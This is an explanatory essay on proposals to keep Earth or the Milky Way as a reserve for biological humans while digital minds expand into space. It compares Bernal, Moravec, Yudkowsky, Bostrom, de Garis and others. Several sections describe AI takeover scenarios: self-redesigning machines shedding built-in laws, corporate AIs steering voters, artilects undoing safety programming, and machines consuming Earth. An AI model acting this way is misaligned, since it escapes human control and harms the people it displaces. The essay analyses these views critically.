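# Proposals to set aside Earth for biological humans as digital minds expand into space

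## What a reserve for biological humans would be

A reserve for biological humans is a territory that people with human bodies and brains would keep for themselves while machines or digital minds use the rest of space. It might be a planet, a planetary system or a whole galaxy. In 1929 the crystallographer J. D. Bernal, in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil*, imagined that scientists would rebuild their bodies and move into space while the rest of humanity stayed on Earth. Since the 1990s a roboticist, a physicist and several philosophers and AI theorists have returned to the idea, most of them because they expect machines that think better than people do and want to know where people would then live.

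The plainest statement of the proposal is *Sanctuary for Humans*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It suggests that after human-level AI arrives, people might reserve Earth or the Solar System forever "for humans and humans only". The promise would be made to everyone now alive, so that they could decide what to do with the rest of the universe without fearing for their own survival.

### Why the question arises

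A digital mind is a mind that runs on computers. Engineers might design one from scratch, as an AI, or scan a human brain in fine detail and run a copy of it in software. The copy is called an upload, and the method is called whole-brain emulation. The physicist Max Tegmark explains in *Life 3.0* (2017) that an upload could live in a virtual world or control a robot body. He adds that most AI researchers and neuroscientists expect designed AI to reach the human level first.

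Nobody has uploaded a person. In *The Age of Robots*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1993) estimated that a computer would need about ten trillion operations a second to emulate a whole brain. He scaled up from the retina, whose detection of edges and motion takes roughly a billion operations a second to reproduce. Single commercial chips now run faster than ten trillion, so if his estimate is roughly right, the obstacles are scanning and software.

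The question of a reserve comes up whether or not digital minds would feel anything, since machines that feel nothing can still fill up space. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, assume that a suitably designed digital mind could be conscious and that its interests could then count morally.

Digital minds would be awkward neighbours mostly because they could multiply so fast. Humans take nine months to produce a baby and many more years to raise an adult, whereas anyone with the hardware could make an exact copy of a mature digital mind almost at once. As long as each new mind earns enough to pay for its hardware, the supply of hardware would keep growing. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, until something else runs short, the digital population could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as the human population would in several centuries.

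Digital minds would probably also take few resources to sustain. They need no housing, transport or clean air, and they do not fall ill or age as bodies do. Shulman and Bostrom expect them to use much less energy than humans. In their hypothetical example, the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, a ratio of 120 to 1.

Computer clocks already tick millions of times faster than human neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds with humanlike abilities could run at least thousands of times faster than people. Tegmark calculates that for a machine that performs one operation every billionth of a second, a tenth of a second would be like four months to a human. Doubling the speed of a mind takes close to double the hardware, at least at first, so a faster mind gets more experience into each calendar year but no more out of each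 computer. A treaty that lasts one human generation would therefore have to hold for what digital minds would experience as many thousands of years.

Most of space is also a better home for machines than for people. Humans need air, water, food, a narrow band of temperatures and shelter from radiation, all of which Earth's biosphere supplies without anyone having to build it. Away from Earth, people must carry part of that biosphere with them. Moravec observes that sunlit vacuum suits electronics and optics but is deadly to the wet chemistry of living things. A small "seed" colony of robots on an asteroid could use local rock and sunlight to grow to almost any size. Bernal made much the same point in 1929, when he wrote that a being that had replaced most of its body with machinery would not need the sealed globes in which ordinary humans would have to live.

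Digital minds do not need Earth and could do well in places where humans cannot, which suggests leaving Earth to humans, who do best there. But both groups use matter and energy, and a digital population that can double at will may eventually find a use for Earth's rock and sunlight.

### Five questions

The proposals differ in which territory the reserve covers, whom it is for, who guarantees it, what its inhabitants can claim, and whether they may leave it or change themselves into something else.

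The reserve is usually Earth. Bernal and Moravec both choose it, though Moravec thinks the Moon might be off limits to industry as well. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, also considers Earth as a refuge for as many people as care to stay. People who held Earth but not the space around the Sun would depend on the builders of any Dyson swarm, a great number of orbiting collectors that capture much or all of a star's light, to let enough light through. *Sanctuary for Humans* leaves open whether the reserve would be the planet or the Solar System.

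In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests a much larger reserve, keeping the Milky Way and giving up nearly all the rest of the accessible universe to hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce the most pleasure. The accessible universe is the part that ships leaving now could still reach. The expansion of space carries galaxies beyond it away too fast for any ship to catch. *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (Haggstrom, 2014) quotes Bostrom's passage at length.

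*Superintelligence 8*, a summary of one chapter of Bostrom's book, gives his estimate that the matter and energy in the reachable universe could support at least 10^85 computational operations, the equivalent of 10^58 emulated human lives. A reader commenting on *How big is the cosmic endowment* cautions that other expanding civilisations may exist, and that humanity would then run into their borders long before it reached the physical limit of its expansion.

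Shulman and Bostrom describe a compromise in which humans get 0.01% of resources and digital minds get the other 99.99%. They don't name a territory for humans. The human share could be a place, but it could equally be an income or a stock of energy, and it need not include Earth.

Proposals for a reserve use the word "humans" loosely. *Sanctuary for Humans* makes its promise to people now alive and would keep the territory human forever, but it does not settle what their children could claim. In the broadest sense, a biological human is a person living in a human body and brain, though writers disagree about how much improvement the term allows. Moravec would let people perfect their health, strength, intelligence and lifespan "within broad human bounds". Yudkowsky means people who prefer to remain within twentieth-century technology when they could have more, and he borrows the name "pedestrians"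 for them. Bostrom would include nonhuman animals in the galaxy he proposes as a preserve. He also hopes that its inhabitants will become posthuman, so over a long enough time it might contain very few biological humans.

A guarantor is whoever or whatever stops others from seizing, buying up or eroding a reserve. The proposals differ most over who or what that would be, partly because they assume different distributions of power. A superintelligence is a mind that far outperforms the best humans in nearly every field. If one arrived well ahead of all rivals, it could become a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. A world government could also be a singleton. Tegmark says an AI that went from below human ability to far above it in days might take control before anyone could copy it, while the same progress over decades would give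 competitors time to catch up. He thinks nobody yet knows which is more likely.

In a world with a singleton, the fate of a reserve depends on what that one agent wants. Yudkowsky's guarantor is a singleton, a benevolent AI called the Sysop that would act as the operating system of the Solar System. In a world of many powers, a reserve needs rules that most of them follow. Moravec would write corporate law into the minds of robot companies. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement. Tegmark's book also describes a "libertarian utopia" with human-only zones on Earth. As Conn (2017) summarizes it in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, humans, uploads and superintelligences live there in peace because they respect property rights.

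Unlike these guarantors, which all have some reason to care about humans, an indifferent AI has goals that give no weight to human survival or welfare. It could be dangerous without being hostile, because it may have other uses for the materials and energy that keep people alive. A reserve could not rely on such an AI's goodwill, but it might survive because destroying it was not worth the effort or because someone more powerful prevented it.

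Possession of Earth would give the inhabitants land and air, but would not by itself entitle them to an income, a vote or any say over what happens outside the reserve. Shulman and Bostrom warn that if firms go on making digital minds until a mind's wage only just covers its running costs, pay could fall too low for a human to live on. People who still had to buy things from the outside economy would then need some other claim on it. Moravec proposes an income from taxes on robot industry, and keeps the vote for humans. Bernal gives those who stay behind "undisputed possession of the earth" and nothing more definite.

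The last issue is the right to leave or change. A reserve that people may not leave is hard to tell from a prison. But if people may turn into anything they like and stay, their free choices could end the human reserve within a few generations. Moravec would let people go beyond the human limits only if they give up their legal standing as humans and move away, with a severance payment. Yudkowsky would offer everyone the choice between uploading and staying on Earth, and would let the undecided stay for a while to think about it. Bostrom would let people change inside the reserve, which is easier to allow because his reserve is a galaxy.

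### The proposals compared

An empty cell means the author does not address the point. Bostrom does not name a guarantor in the passage Haggstrom quotes, but in the scenario a superintelligence carries out the division.

| Proposal | Territory | For whom | Guarantor | Entitlements | Leaving or changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernal, 1929 | Earth | People who have not altered their bodies | | Undisputed possession of the planet | |
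| Moravec, 1993 | Earth, perhaps the Moon | Humans within "broad human bounds" | Corporate law inside robot minds, with police clauses | Tax-funded income, the vote, police protection | Yes, on giving up human legal standing; severance payment |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | Earth, if enough people want it | People who choose to stay biological | The Sysop, a single AI | Protection from abuse and forced assimilation | Upload, stay, or stay for a time |
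| Bostrom, 2014, as quoted by Haggstrom | The Milky Way | Humans and nonhuman animals | A superintelligence, by implication | The use of one galaxy | May become posthuman inside it |
| Tegmark, 2017 | Human-only zones on Earth | Humans without technological enhancement | Property rights | What they own | |
| Shulman and Bostrom, 2020 | | Humans | A supermajority of digital minds that favour the arrangement | 0.01% of resources | |
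| *Sanctuary for Humans* | Earth or the Solar System | Humans now alive | | | |

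## Machines leave for space and humans keep Earth, from Bernal to Moravec

The oldest argument for a human Earth is that machines do better in space and humans do better on Earth, so the two would separate because it suits them both, without needing a treaty or anyone's kindness. Bernal sketched the idea, and Moravec worked out laws, taxes and terms of departure for it, though he did not expect the arrangement to last.

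### Bernal's two kinds of humanity

Bernal starts by asking what people will live for once everyone has enough to eat, which he expected to happen, though perhaps only after centuries. He suggests that some people might then make thinking the purpose of their lives rather than a means of survival. He compares them with the first animals to leave the sea, when most fish stayed in the water. Part of humanity could likewise become something new while the rest went on much as before.

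Bernal believes earlier elites never split off from the species because they differed from other people only superficially and were not advancing themselves, so everyone else could catch up. Scientists might be different, because once they began to mechanise their bodies and settle in space, a real barrier would separate them from unaltered people. He guesses that scientists and those who thought like them might make up ten per cent of the world's population. If this minority went its own way, nobody would have to force the change on the comfortable majority, who might not notice how far it had gone until it was too late to stop it.

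Bernal also gives reasons why the split might never happen. Science depends on the rest of humanity for the workers who keep its laboratories running and for new scientists, since nobody can tell which infants will grow up to be geniuses. Scientists also share the loyalties of their neighbours and would be shocked at the thought of abandoning them. He thinks these ties were strong enough in his own day to prevent a split, but he expects them to weaken as scientific institutions acquire their own money and eventually, in some future Soviet state, become the government. He gives his whole scheme, or something like it, about an even chance of happening.

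Bernal warns that one world may not have room for both altered and unaltered humans. The "better organized beings" would then have to reduce the numbers of the others, in self-defence, until the others no longer seriously inconvenienced them. To avoid this, the altered people could move to space and leave Earth to the unaltered. They would look back on the old mankind with "a curious reverence". Earth might even become a "human zoo", managed so cleverly that the people in it would not know they were there for observation and experiment.

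The people in space would preserve Earth as a zoo because they are curious about what lives there. But curiosity could also lead them to interfere. They could change the conditions or end the experiment, and subjects who did not know about it could not object. Bernal thinks the prospect should please both the scientists and the humanists who want a good life on Earth, but admits that it doesn't, because people want a future with some mystery. He does not discuss what would happen to the zoo if its keepers lost interest or wanted the planet for something else.

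### Taxes, votes and built-in law

In 1993 Moravec expected robots to reason as well as humans by about 2040, and to have taken over farming, manufacturing and most other work by the middle of the century. People would then earn their living by entertaining and serving one another. But robots do not buy entertainment, so he argued that the money people spent on food and goods would flow into the robot industries and not come back. In the extreme case, warehouses would fill with goods that nobody could afford.

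The owners of the companies would still collect dividends. Moravec doubts that a majority with free time and the vote would accept depending on a hereditary minority, and he expects the majority to vote itself an income from taxes on the companies. In the United States, Social Security could deliver the money if the government supplemented pensions from corporate taxes and gradually lowered the retirement age until people qualified at birth. He also mentions a proposal by James Albus, of the National Bureau of Standards, to give every citizen stock in trusts that own automated industries.

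Communities could not tax as heavily as they liked, because companies would move elsewhere. In Dike Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, Moravec suggests that international rules, overseen by something like the United Nations or the World Bank, could protect countries too weak to manage alone. A robot company would have to pay taxes to the local population wherever it settled.

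Under this system, companies pay tax, the tax becomes people's income, and people spend it on what the companies make. Humans supply nothing that a robot company physically needs. They matter to the company because the law makes it pay them and because it competes for their business.

The arrangement therefore depends on the law, which humans would control in two ways. First, only humans would vote. Moravec sees no motive for extending the vote to robots, and he has few qualms about keeping even very superior minds in "disenfranchised bondage", since engineers can build a robot to enjoy its position. Second, humans would write the law into the companies' software. Moravec pictures a corporate mind as a set of powerful planning modules, which work out the consequences of each action, joined to much simpler modules that score those consequences as good or bad. The scoring modules determine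 the company's goals, so humans would put the entire body of corporate law into them, including human rights and limits on monopoly, with weights to settle conflicts between laws. A company built this way would not want to cheat, but it might still find creative readings of the rules, so Moravec allows for a period of tuning.

Accident or malice could still produce a rogue company of superhuman intelligence. To guard against this, Moravec proposes police clauses, built-in laws that would make the other companies jointly suppress it by refusing it services or by force. Anti-trust clauses would make any company that grew too large split into competitors. He briefly adds that the police clauses might be extended to defend Earth against threats from within the Solar System.

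Voters are a weak point in this design. Moravec says companies would try to win customers by building ever more detailed models of human psychology and steering people with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". These people would also vote on the laws inside the companies' minds, so a company whose laws did not forbid it could nudge them towards looser laws without cheating.

Moravec likes to compare a retired humanity to the rich oil states of the Gulf, where foreign labour does much of the work and most citizens seem content. Writing after Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait, he remarks that only their poorer neighbours endanger their stability. In the future he describes, the neighbours who endanger humanity would live in space.

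### The exit clause

The laws built into companies would not bind a person. Someone who replaced their body and brain with machinery that could keep growing might become as powerful as a rogue company, with nobody able to hold them to account. If governments banned such changes, Moravec expects that some people would make them in secret, leading to "very ugly confrontations" when the authorities found out. Without any limits, transformed people might damage the planet, on purpose or by accident. His rule is therefore that anyone who grows beyond the human range has to leave Earth.

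The terms are strict. Renouncing legal standing as a human means giving up

- the protection of the corporate police,
- the subsidised income,
- the vote, in local matters and in wider ones,
- the right to live on Earth.

In return, the emigrant gets a severance payment large enough to set up a comfortable homestead in space, and then complete freedom, "without further help or hindrance from home". Moravec adds that voters might let people do both. One version of a person, psychologically altered to prefer staying, would remain on Earth while a bolder version emigrated with a subsidy. *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, a shorter version of the essay, repeats the whole clause almost word for word.

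This is a sensible way to keep the peace on Earth. The people most likely to break the limits get what they want, and the police have fewer secret conversions to hunt down. The drawback comes later, because Earth's taxpayers would be paying to establish a nearby population of fast-growing minds that owe them nothing.

### How the laws would fade

According to Moravec, companies would move into space as well. Taxes on large and dangerous facilities would push them off Earth, and the demands of jaded human customers would force them into ever bigger research projects. In space a company could build on a huge scale, use a lot of energy cheaply and keep dangerous organisms away from everyone. Its research division would only need to send new designs back to Earth.

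The division has a reason to care about Earth as long as its parent company trades there. But the parent can fail, which would leave the division with energy, raw materials and a superhuman mind, but no customers and no taxes to pay. Moravec calls these orphaned divisions and the emigrant humans "Exes", short for ex-companies and ex-humans.

The Exes would not need to rebel to be free of built-in laws. Those laws deal with people and taxes, so they would rarely apply to an ex-company far from both. An ex-company would also keep redesigning itself, with no human voters to direct the changes, and the laws would have less influence after each revision. Ex-humans would have no built-in laws from the start.

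Competition, rather than law, would then shape the Exes. Moravec expects them to trade, merge and specialise, and to settle most of their quarrels by compromise. But an Ex that failed to keep up with its neighbours would probably "be eaten", and the winner would repurpose its matter, energy and useful thoughts. He thinks humans who wait too long to leave Earth may routinely meet the same fate, which would make the right to leave less valuable the longer a person waited to use it. He compares these latecomers to newly hatched turtles scrambling down a beach under a flock of hungry birds.

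Parts of the essay are more hopeful. Moravec thinks ex-companies would probably keep much of corporate law, and ex-humans their decency, as part of a "constitution" of basic principles that they seldom changed. Immortal beings able to remember billions of others would also have good reason to protect their reputations, so they should keep their promises to one another. It is much less certain that an Ex would lose standing for breaking promises to humans, who would have little to trade. The constitutions would also evolve, since Exes with more effective ones would become more numerous. To last, a scruple about Earth would have to require few resources or be useful in some other way.

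The companies that still obeyed human law would have to defend the planet, but Moravec says that the frontier would develop faster than Earth's tame economy. Even a small difference in growth rates would compound. If both sides started equal, and the Exes doubled their capacity every twelve months while the defenders took thirteen because they pay taxes and follow safety rules, the Exes would have about 14 times the defenders' capacity after fifty years and about 200 times after a hundred.

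The defenders would be established first and could try to stop dangerous Exes while the Exes were still weak. But the exit clause promises ex-humans freedom from any hindrance from Earth, and Earth could hardly keep that promise while also policing the emigrants early enough for policing to work.

### Earth absorbed

Moravec conceded most of this in 1995. In *Superhumanism*, a profile for *Wired*, Charles Platt told him that the police clauses were a second set of rules to deal with robots that broke the first set, and that the system looked unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He said everything would depend on how people crafted the machines and the laws, which he called the most important thing humanity would ever do. He then said that a research division whose parent company had gone out of business would become "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife".

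In the forecast he gave Platt, the wild machines soon use up the loose material and sunlight around them. They seldom fight, because fighting wastes energy and a third party can eat what is left of the losers. Instead, they compete by shrinking their parts and packing more computation into each lump of matter, so that they can think better with what they already have.

In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) estimates how much data the Solar System's matter could store. He allows 10^18 bits for a human with some surroundings, so a city of a million takes 10^24 bits. The Solar System has about 10^56 atoms. If every hundred atoms held one bit, the total would be 10^54 bits, enough for 10^30 such cities. Machines that could build at anything like that density could turn a planet of ordinary rock into a great deal of storage.

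The outcome is a sphere of dense computation that expands towards Earth. Moravec told Platt that he did not think humanity would last long under those conditions, and that the takeover would be "swift and painless". He did not count this as a loss because he thought of the robots as humanity's children, who would be curious about their origins and could recreate human civilisation in simulation with little effort.

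Moravec had held this view for some years. An excerpt from a book he was then writing, printed with Blair's interview, describes a bubble of computation that records the old universe as it consumes it. The bubble takes in whole biospheres, whose inhabitants may carry on inside as simulations without noticing any change, even the loss of their planet. The people in Bernal's zoo would likewise not know that anyone was watching them.

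Bernal and Moravec both rely on curiosity to make the stronger party preserve humans, but Moravec's version shows that curiosity would do little to protect a reserve. Curiosity gives the stronger party a reason to preserve information about people. If machines could store that information elsewhere using fewer resources, curiosity would give them no further reason to leave Earth alone. A reserve for biological humans needs a protector who cares about living bodies and the place they live in.

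According to Marc Millis's notes from a NASA workshop on *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec suggested that the machines might offer people an improved synthetic home in exchange for all of Earth's raw materials, including human bodies. He argued that humans could not compete in such a home unless they gave up the simulated senses that kept them separate individuals. As an alternative, he imagined pockets of humanity scattered through a universe dominated by machines.

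Some participants doubted that practically immortal beings would keep competing. Others wondered whether the machines might become addicted to pleasures of their own making and trouble nobody. Earth would be safe if every machine did this, but a few that kept expanding would be enough to use up whatever the others left alone.

By the time of his book *Robot* (1999), Moravec openly presented humanity's retirement as temporary. In his synopsis, *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, he distinguishes "tame" superintelligences from "wild" ones. People could induce the tame kind to protect and support them "for a while", much as some grown children look after elderly parents, though this would take planning and "diligent maintenance". In his view, however, the future belongs to the wild kind. His forecast had hardly changed since the early 1990s, but his advice was blunter. He wrote that humanity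 should give its machines every advantage and "bow out" when it could no longer contribute.

### De Garis and the case against letting them go

Moravec gives convincing reasons for machines to leave Earth. Space offers energy, room and raw materials, while Earth has taxes and safety rules. These are reasons to build the next factory elsewhere while there are plenty of empty sites, but not to stay away from Earth once the good sites are taken. Taxes and safety rules deter only those who would obey them, and a machine that wanted Earth for its matter would not be put off by a climate that is bad for electronics.

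In *The Artilect War*, drafted in 2001 and published in 2005, the AI researcher Hugo de Garis imagines people who see this risk and refuse to take it. He calls a godlike machine an "artilect", short for artificial intellect. Cosmists want to build artilects and believe that doing so is humanity's destiny. Terrans want nobody to build them, because artilects might treat humans as humans treat mosquitoes. De Garis, who was building artificial brains at Utah State University, described himself as privately a Cosmist and publicly a Terran.

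His Terrans consider letting the Cosmists take rockets to distant planets or other stars and do their experiments there, but they reject the idea. However far away the artilects were built, they could kill the Cosmists and come back for Earth. Even if the Cosmists sincerely promised never to return, they could not promise the same for minds they had yet to build.

De Garis also does not trust laws built into the machines to protect humans. The human brain has about a quadrillion connections, far too many for an engineer to lay out by hand, so he expects engineers to evolve artificial brains by making random changes, testing the results and keeping whatever works. They would not understand the resulting brains or be able to predict their behavior. A passage quoted in the forum thread *Are you a Cosmist or a Terran?* applies this point to circuits meant to prevent harm to humans. Random changes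 to the instructions for growing the circuits could alter the circuits themselves, and a clever enough artilect could undo its programming.

Moravec would answer that a machine built to enjoy obeying the law has no motive to undo it. The two men disagree about machines that stay on Earth under human supervision, but much less about machines that redesign themselves far from any human, which are the ones that could threaten a reserve on Earth.

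In a later paper with the same title, de Garis argues that the Terrans will have to strike early. They may hope that the artilects will go off in search of bigger things and ignore "puny humans", but they have to prepare for the worst, and they can win a war only before artilects exist. They are willing to kill millions of Cosmists to save billions of other people. They would also kill the "Cyborgs", people who add artificial parts to their own brains, because an advanced Cyborg looks to them like an artilect in disguise. The Cosmists can anticipate this and will arm themselves first. De Garis expects the war to come in the second half of this century and to kill billions.

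His numbers are weak. He estimates the death toll by extending a curve through the Napoleonic Wars (1 million dead), the First World War (20 million) and the Second (50 to 100 million), but three wars cannot show how many people a fourth would kill, or whether it will happen. He also reports that audiences at his talks split about evenly when he asks whether humanity should build artilects, with the larger side usually at 60 per cent or less. People who attend such talks are unlikely to be representative of humanity, and their votes do not show that they would kill over the issue.

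The first strike could also bring about what the Terrans fear. In a mailing-list post, *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, Hal Finney (1997) compared Moravec's forecast with de Garis's. Moravec expected a temporary stability, in which the AIs in space left Earth alone while their abilities matured. De Garis expected the Cosmists to flee into space and the Terrans to go after them, so the Cosmists would need weapons as quickly as possible. Any Cosmists who survived would then see Earth as a threat, when they might otherwise have ignored it. A first strike makes sense for the Terrans only if they can be nearly sure of reaching everyone, and Cosmists who had already left for space would be the hardest to reach.

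A 2025 essay in the magazine Mindplex still defends the peaceful version. It rejects de Garis's view that the survival of the human race is at stake, arguing that AI "mind children" would carry the race on. It predicts that most artilects will eventually move to the stars and leave the Solar System to "organic humans 1.0", with a kind of embassy for people who later want to join them as uploads. The essay compares humans in an artilect civilisation to gut bacteria, which the human body has room for and needs. Gut bacteria help digest food and make vitamins, but the essay names no comparable service that humans would perform for artilects. It also doesn't explain why artilects that ran short of matter or sunlight elsewhere would not come back for the Solar System's supply.

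## A reserve as a moral bargain between humans and digital minds

Moravec's machines would leave Earth alone only while it suited them. Bostrom and several later writers defend a reserve on moral grounds. They argue that space is so large that digital minds could leave humans a home and lose almost nothing, while humans would get most of what they could want. They conclude that fair-minded members of both groups should agree to a reserve.

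### Minds that do more with less

Shulman and Bostrom call a being a super-beneficiary if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. Engineers may one day be able to build such beings. The idea goes back to the philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined "utility monsters" that gain far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. He meant them as an objection to utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most total well-being.

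Energy-efficient digital minds would get more life out of each unit of energy than humans do, and Shulman and Bostrom think they might also enjoy that life more. Human pleasures evolved to make people eat and mate, so hunger limits the enjoyment of food, and boredom wears down most other pleasures. A designer could leave out those limits and might even be able to create pleasures stronger than any that humans feel. An animal that stays in a fire can lose all its future offspring within seconds, while no single meal or mating gains it as much. Evolution therefore favored extreme pain more than extreme pleasure, but an engineered mind could have pleasures as strong as the worst human torments.

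If well-being consists in getting what one wants, it is even easier to produce, since a designer could build a mind whose main wish is that at least fourteen stars exist. Some philosophers would not count so odd a wish, but a virtual world could also supply friendship, knowledge and achievement with few resources. Shulman and Bostrom add that it would be a strange coincidence if human brains were the best size and shape for producing well-being. Much of the cortex processes detailed vision, yet blind people are no less conscious than anyone else.

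*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, challenges several of these steps. Large numbers of digital minds would not make any one of them a super-beneficiary. A mind that never tired of a pleasure might get stuck on it, which would be a poor life if a good life needs variety. The critic also doubts that one mind's greatest pleasure can be more intense than another's, because there is no agreed way to compare them. These doubts don't refute the argument from energy use, since a digital mind no happier than a human would still produce more happiness per unit of energy if it ran on a hundredth as much. But the critic points out that Shulman and Bostrom give little evidence that digital minds would need so little energy, either.

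If super-beneficiaries come to exist, simple utilitarianism rules out a reserve. Shulman and Bostrom accept that, on this view, humans ought to hand over everything and let themselves die out once they are no longer useful. Even a small reserve would be unjustified, because every acre of it would do more good if digital minds used it.

People who reject utilitarianism could reach a similar conclusion. Suppose a government pays everyone the same basic income, including digital minds. As the number of digital minds grows, the payment falls below what a human needs to live. If the government instead tries to do the most good with each payment, it will fund a year of life for a digital mind rather than a day for a human. One reply is that many countries pay disabled people extra without treating anyone else unfairly, so a state could pay humans more because they need more. That seems right, but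 digital minds would hold most of the votes, so they would have to agree.

### One galaxy in a hundred billion

Bostrom's proposal for a preserve comes from a discussion of what goals to give a superintelligence. One option is to tell it to work out what is objectively right and then do it. He considers the possibility that the right answer is hedonistic utilitarianism, which counts only pleasure and suffering. The AI might then convert the accessible universe into hedonium. Bostrom explains in *Science AMA series* that it might do this by making "computronium", matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible, and running euphoric digital minds on it. Existing human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so everyone would probably die.

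Bostrom would prefer to set aside the Milky Way, where civilisations could last for billions of years, because about a hundred billion other galaxies would still be used to produce pleasure. The preserve's inhabitants could become posthuman, so anyone who wanted to keep a place for human bodies would need a separate arrangement within it.

He concedes that someone who prefers this outcome does not give morality absolute priority. But he thinks the preference is consistent with "placing great weight on morality", because the AI would still achieve nearly all the good it could have.

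Haggstrom, a mathematician, denies this. He imagines Bostrom writing the last lines of the AI's program and choosing between a universe that is all hedonium and one that is all hedonium except for the Milky Way. The total value of each universe is the value outside the Milky Way plus the value inside it. The outside value is the same in both, so Bostrom's decision only affects whether the Milky Way becomes hedonium or a home for humans and their descendants.

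In Haggstrom's illustration, the preserve might support 10^24 beings who thrive for trillions of years, whereas the same galaxy converted to hedonium might support 10^45 beings who are even happier for about as long. Choosing the preserve would mean giving up 10^21 happier lives for every life lived in it. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, as the scenario assumes, this would be many orders of magnitude worse than every other immoral act in the planet's history. The pleasure in other galaxies would not excuse the choice, just as the survival of more than seven billion other people would not excuse a murder.

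Haggstrom admits that he too would prefer to keep the Milky Way. He does not know what he would do if the choice were his, and thinks he might even give in to the argument from fractions he has just condemned. He objects that Bostrom presents the preference as compatible with taking morality very seriously.

One of the objection's two assumptions is that value adds up, so that a galaxy full of pleasure adds as much value when a hundred billion others already exist as it would alone. Someone who thinks that each addition of the same good counts for less can reject this, though a hedonistic utilitarian would answer that the existence of other minds doesn't reduce the pleasure a mind feels.

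The other assumption is that the choice about the Milky Way has no effect anywhere else. This holds for a lone programmer with the final say, but not for people who are still negotiating. Suppose humans could block the project and would allow it only if they could keep the Milky Way. The utilitarians would be giving up one galaxy in a hundred billion. If their promise raised the chance of getting the others by more than about one in a hundred billion, the deal would increase the total pleasure they could expect.

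### Reasons to keep something back

Even without a negotiation, there may be reasons to refuse to turn everything into hedonium, one being that the theory behind the conversion could be wrong. In KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 24* (2015), a reading-group discussion of Bostrom's book, the commenter diegocaleiro says he is "mildly shocked" by Haggstrom's view. He thinks people who had built a moral AI and filled more than 99.9% of the universe with good things could hardly be monsters for wanting to keep their own small galaxy. He adds that they might still be unsure about morality after the AI had thought hard about it, and that the universe might be infinite, in which case one galaxy would add only a finite amount to an infinite total. Another commenter, LawrenceC, replies that by this last argument no finite action would matter, so it would excuse any atrocity as well as the preserve.

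Moral uncertainty is more promising, but its effect depends on how one handles it. Someone who gives hedonistic utilitarianism a one per cent chance of being right might multiply the stakes by that chance. With Haggstrom's numbers, hedonium still comes to 10^43 expected lives against 10^24 in the preserve, so this person should give up the preserve for a theory they think is almost certainly false. Someone who instead gave each moral theory a share of the resources in proportion to its probability would keep much more than one galaxy. Shulman and Bostrom note both possibilities and find it more plausible to set something aside for existing humans, though they do not argue for this at length.

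In *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, Baum and Owe (2022) of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, propose preserving Earth and some space around it while optimizing the rest of the accessible universe for some conception of moral value. They see the reserve as insurance against mistakes in engineering as well as in philosophy. An AI told to maximize happiness might misunderstand and fill the universe with smiley faces, but the preserved Earth would still have some value even if nothing else did. They admit that the insurance fails if the same mistake also breaks the boundary around Earth. This might well happen with a single AI, since one that misunderstood "happiness" so badly could misunderstand "Earth" too.

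Baum and Owe also suggest that preserving Earth might be the best use of it. If keeping a living planet much as it is has value, that value could outweigh what an optimizer would add here. Haggstrom's comparison would then favor preservation instead, at least for Earth. The argument is weaker for the rest of the Milky Way, where no one has found any life to preserve.

A different reply appeals to the philosopher Jan Narveson's view that morality concerns the happiness of people who exist, not the creation of more happy people. On this view, the beings who would have lived as hedonium lose nothing if nobody creates them, whereas the AI would kill billions of humans by converting Earth. This answers Haggstrom at the moment of his imagined choice, when none of the 10^45 beings exists.

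Shulman and Bostrom object that a strict version of Narveson's view would give people no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. They are more sympathetic to giving existing people some extra weight. The forum critic answers that the climate example does not settle the matter, because someone can think that creating happy people is neutral and still think it wrong to leave future people worse off.

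However, the duty to existing people protects those alive when the AI is about to act, but gives no special protection to a reserve for their descendants a thousand years later. By then, super-beneficiaries may also exist and could appeal to the same duty.

Sparing the Milky Way is a sacrifice mainly for classical utilitarians, who want the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. HedWeb, the website of the philosopher David Pearce, discusses a similar plan to surround the sentient beings of the Local Supercluster, a group of many thousands of galaxies, with hedonium. Only classical utilitarians might think this a duty. Most preference utilitarians, who want to satisfy minds' desires, would be indifferent to it, as would most negative utilitarians, who want to reduce suffering.

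Finally, it may be wrong to take what other people hold, even to put it to better use. Under many deontological theories, which judge actions by duties as well as by results, giving away your own property is generous but optional, while giving away someone else's is wrong. Haggstrom's programmer would then be permitted to sacrifice himself but not to hand over a planet where billions of other people live. The forum critic warns against assuming that these theories require little of the rich, since at least one philosopher has argued that contractualism, usually classed as deontological, requires as much giving as utilitarianism does.

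This reply is a much stronger argument for reserving Earth than for reserving a galaxy. People have built their lives on Earth, but as Baum and Owe observe, humanity has so far sent five probes outside the Solar System. Nobody has a claim to the Milky Way by possession, so an AI that used it for hedonium would not be stealing from anyone, as long as it left the Solar System alone.

Shulman and Bostrom also consider whether humans are justified in favouring their own kind, much as states spend more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners. They urge caution, because people once used similar reasoning to defend racial oppression. If this preference is based on closeness rather than species, it would also extend to digital advisers and assistants, who may be closer to the people they work with than human strangers on the other side of the world.

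### One part in ten thousand

Shulman and Bostrom consider a split that leaves humans 0.01% of resources and gives the rest to digital super-beneficiaries. For a total utilitarian, this is about 99.99% as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that from an ordinary human point of view it may also be "90+%" as desirable as giving humans everything, because digital minds would make the economy much richer.

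The forum critic objects that they assert the 90% figure for humans without explaining how they reached it. Presumably they assume that once people are very rich, more wealth does little for them. But the critic recalls that Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* suggested a future society might find expensive new ways for humans to reach very high levels of well-being. Bostrom was tentative in both papers, so the two don't contradict each other, but the older one gives a reason to doubt the 90% figure.

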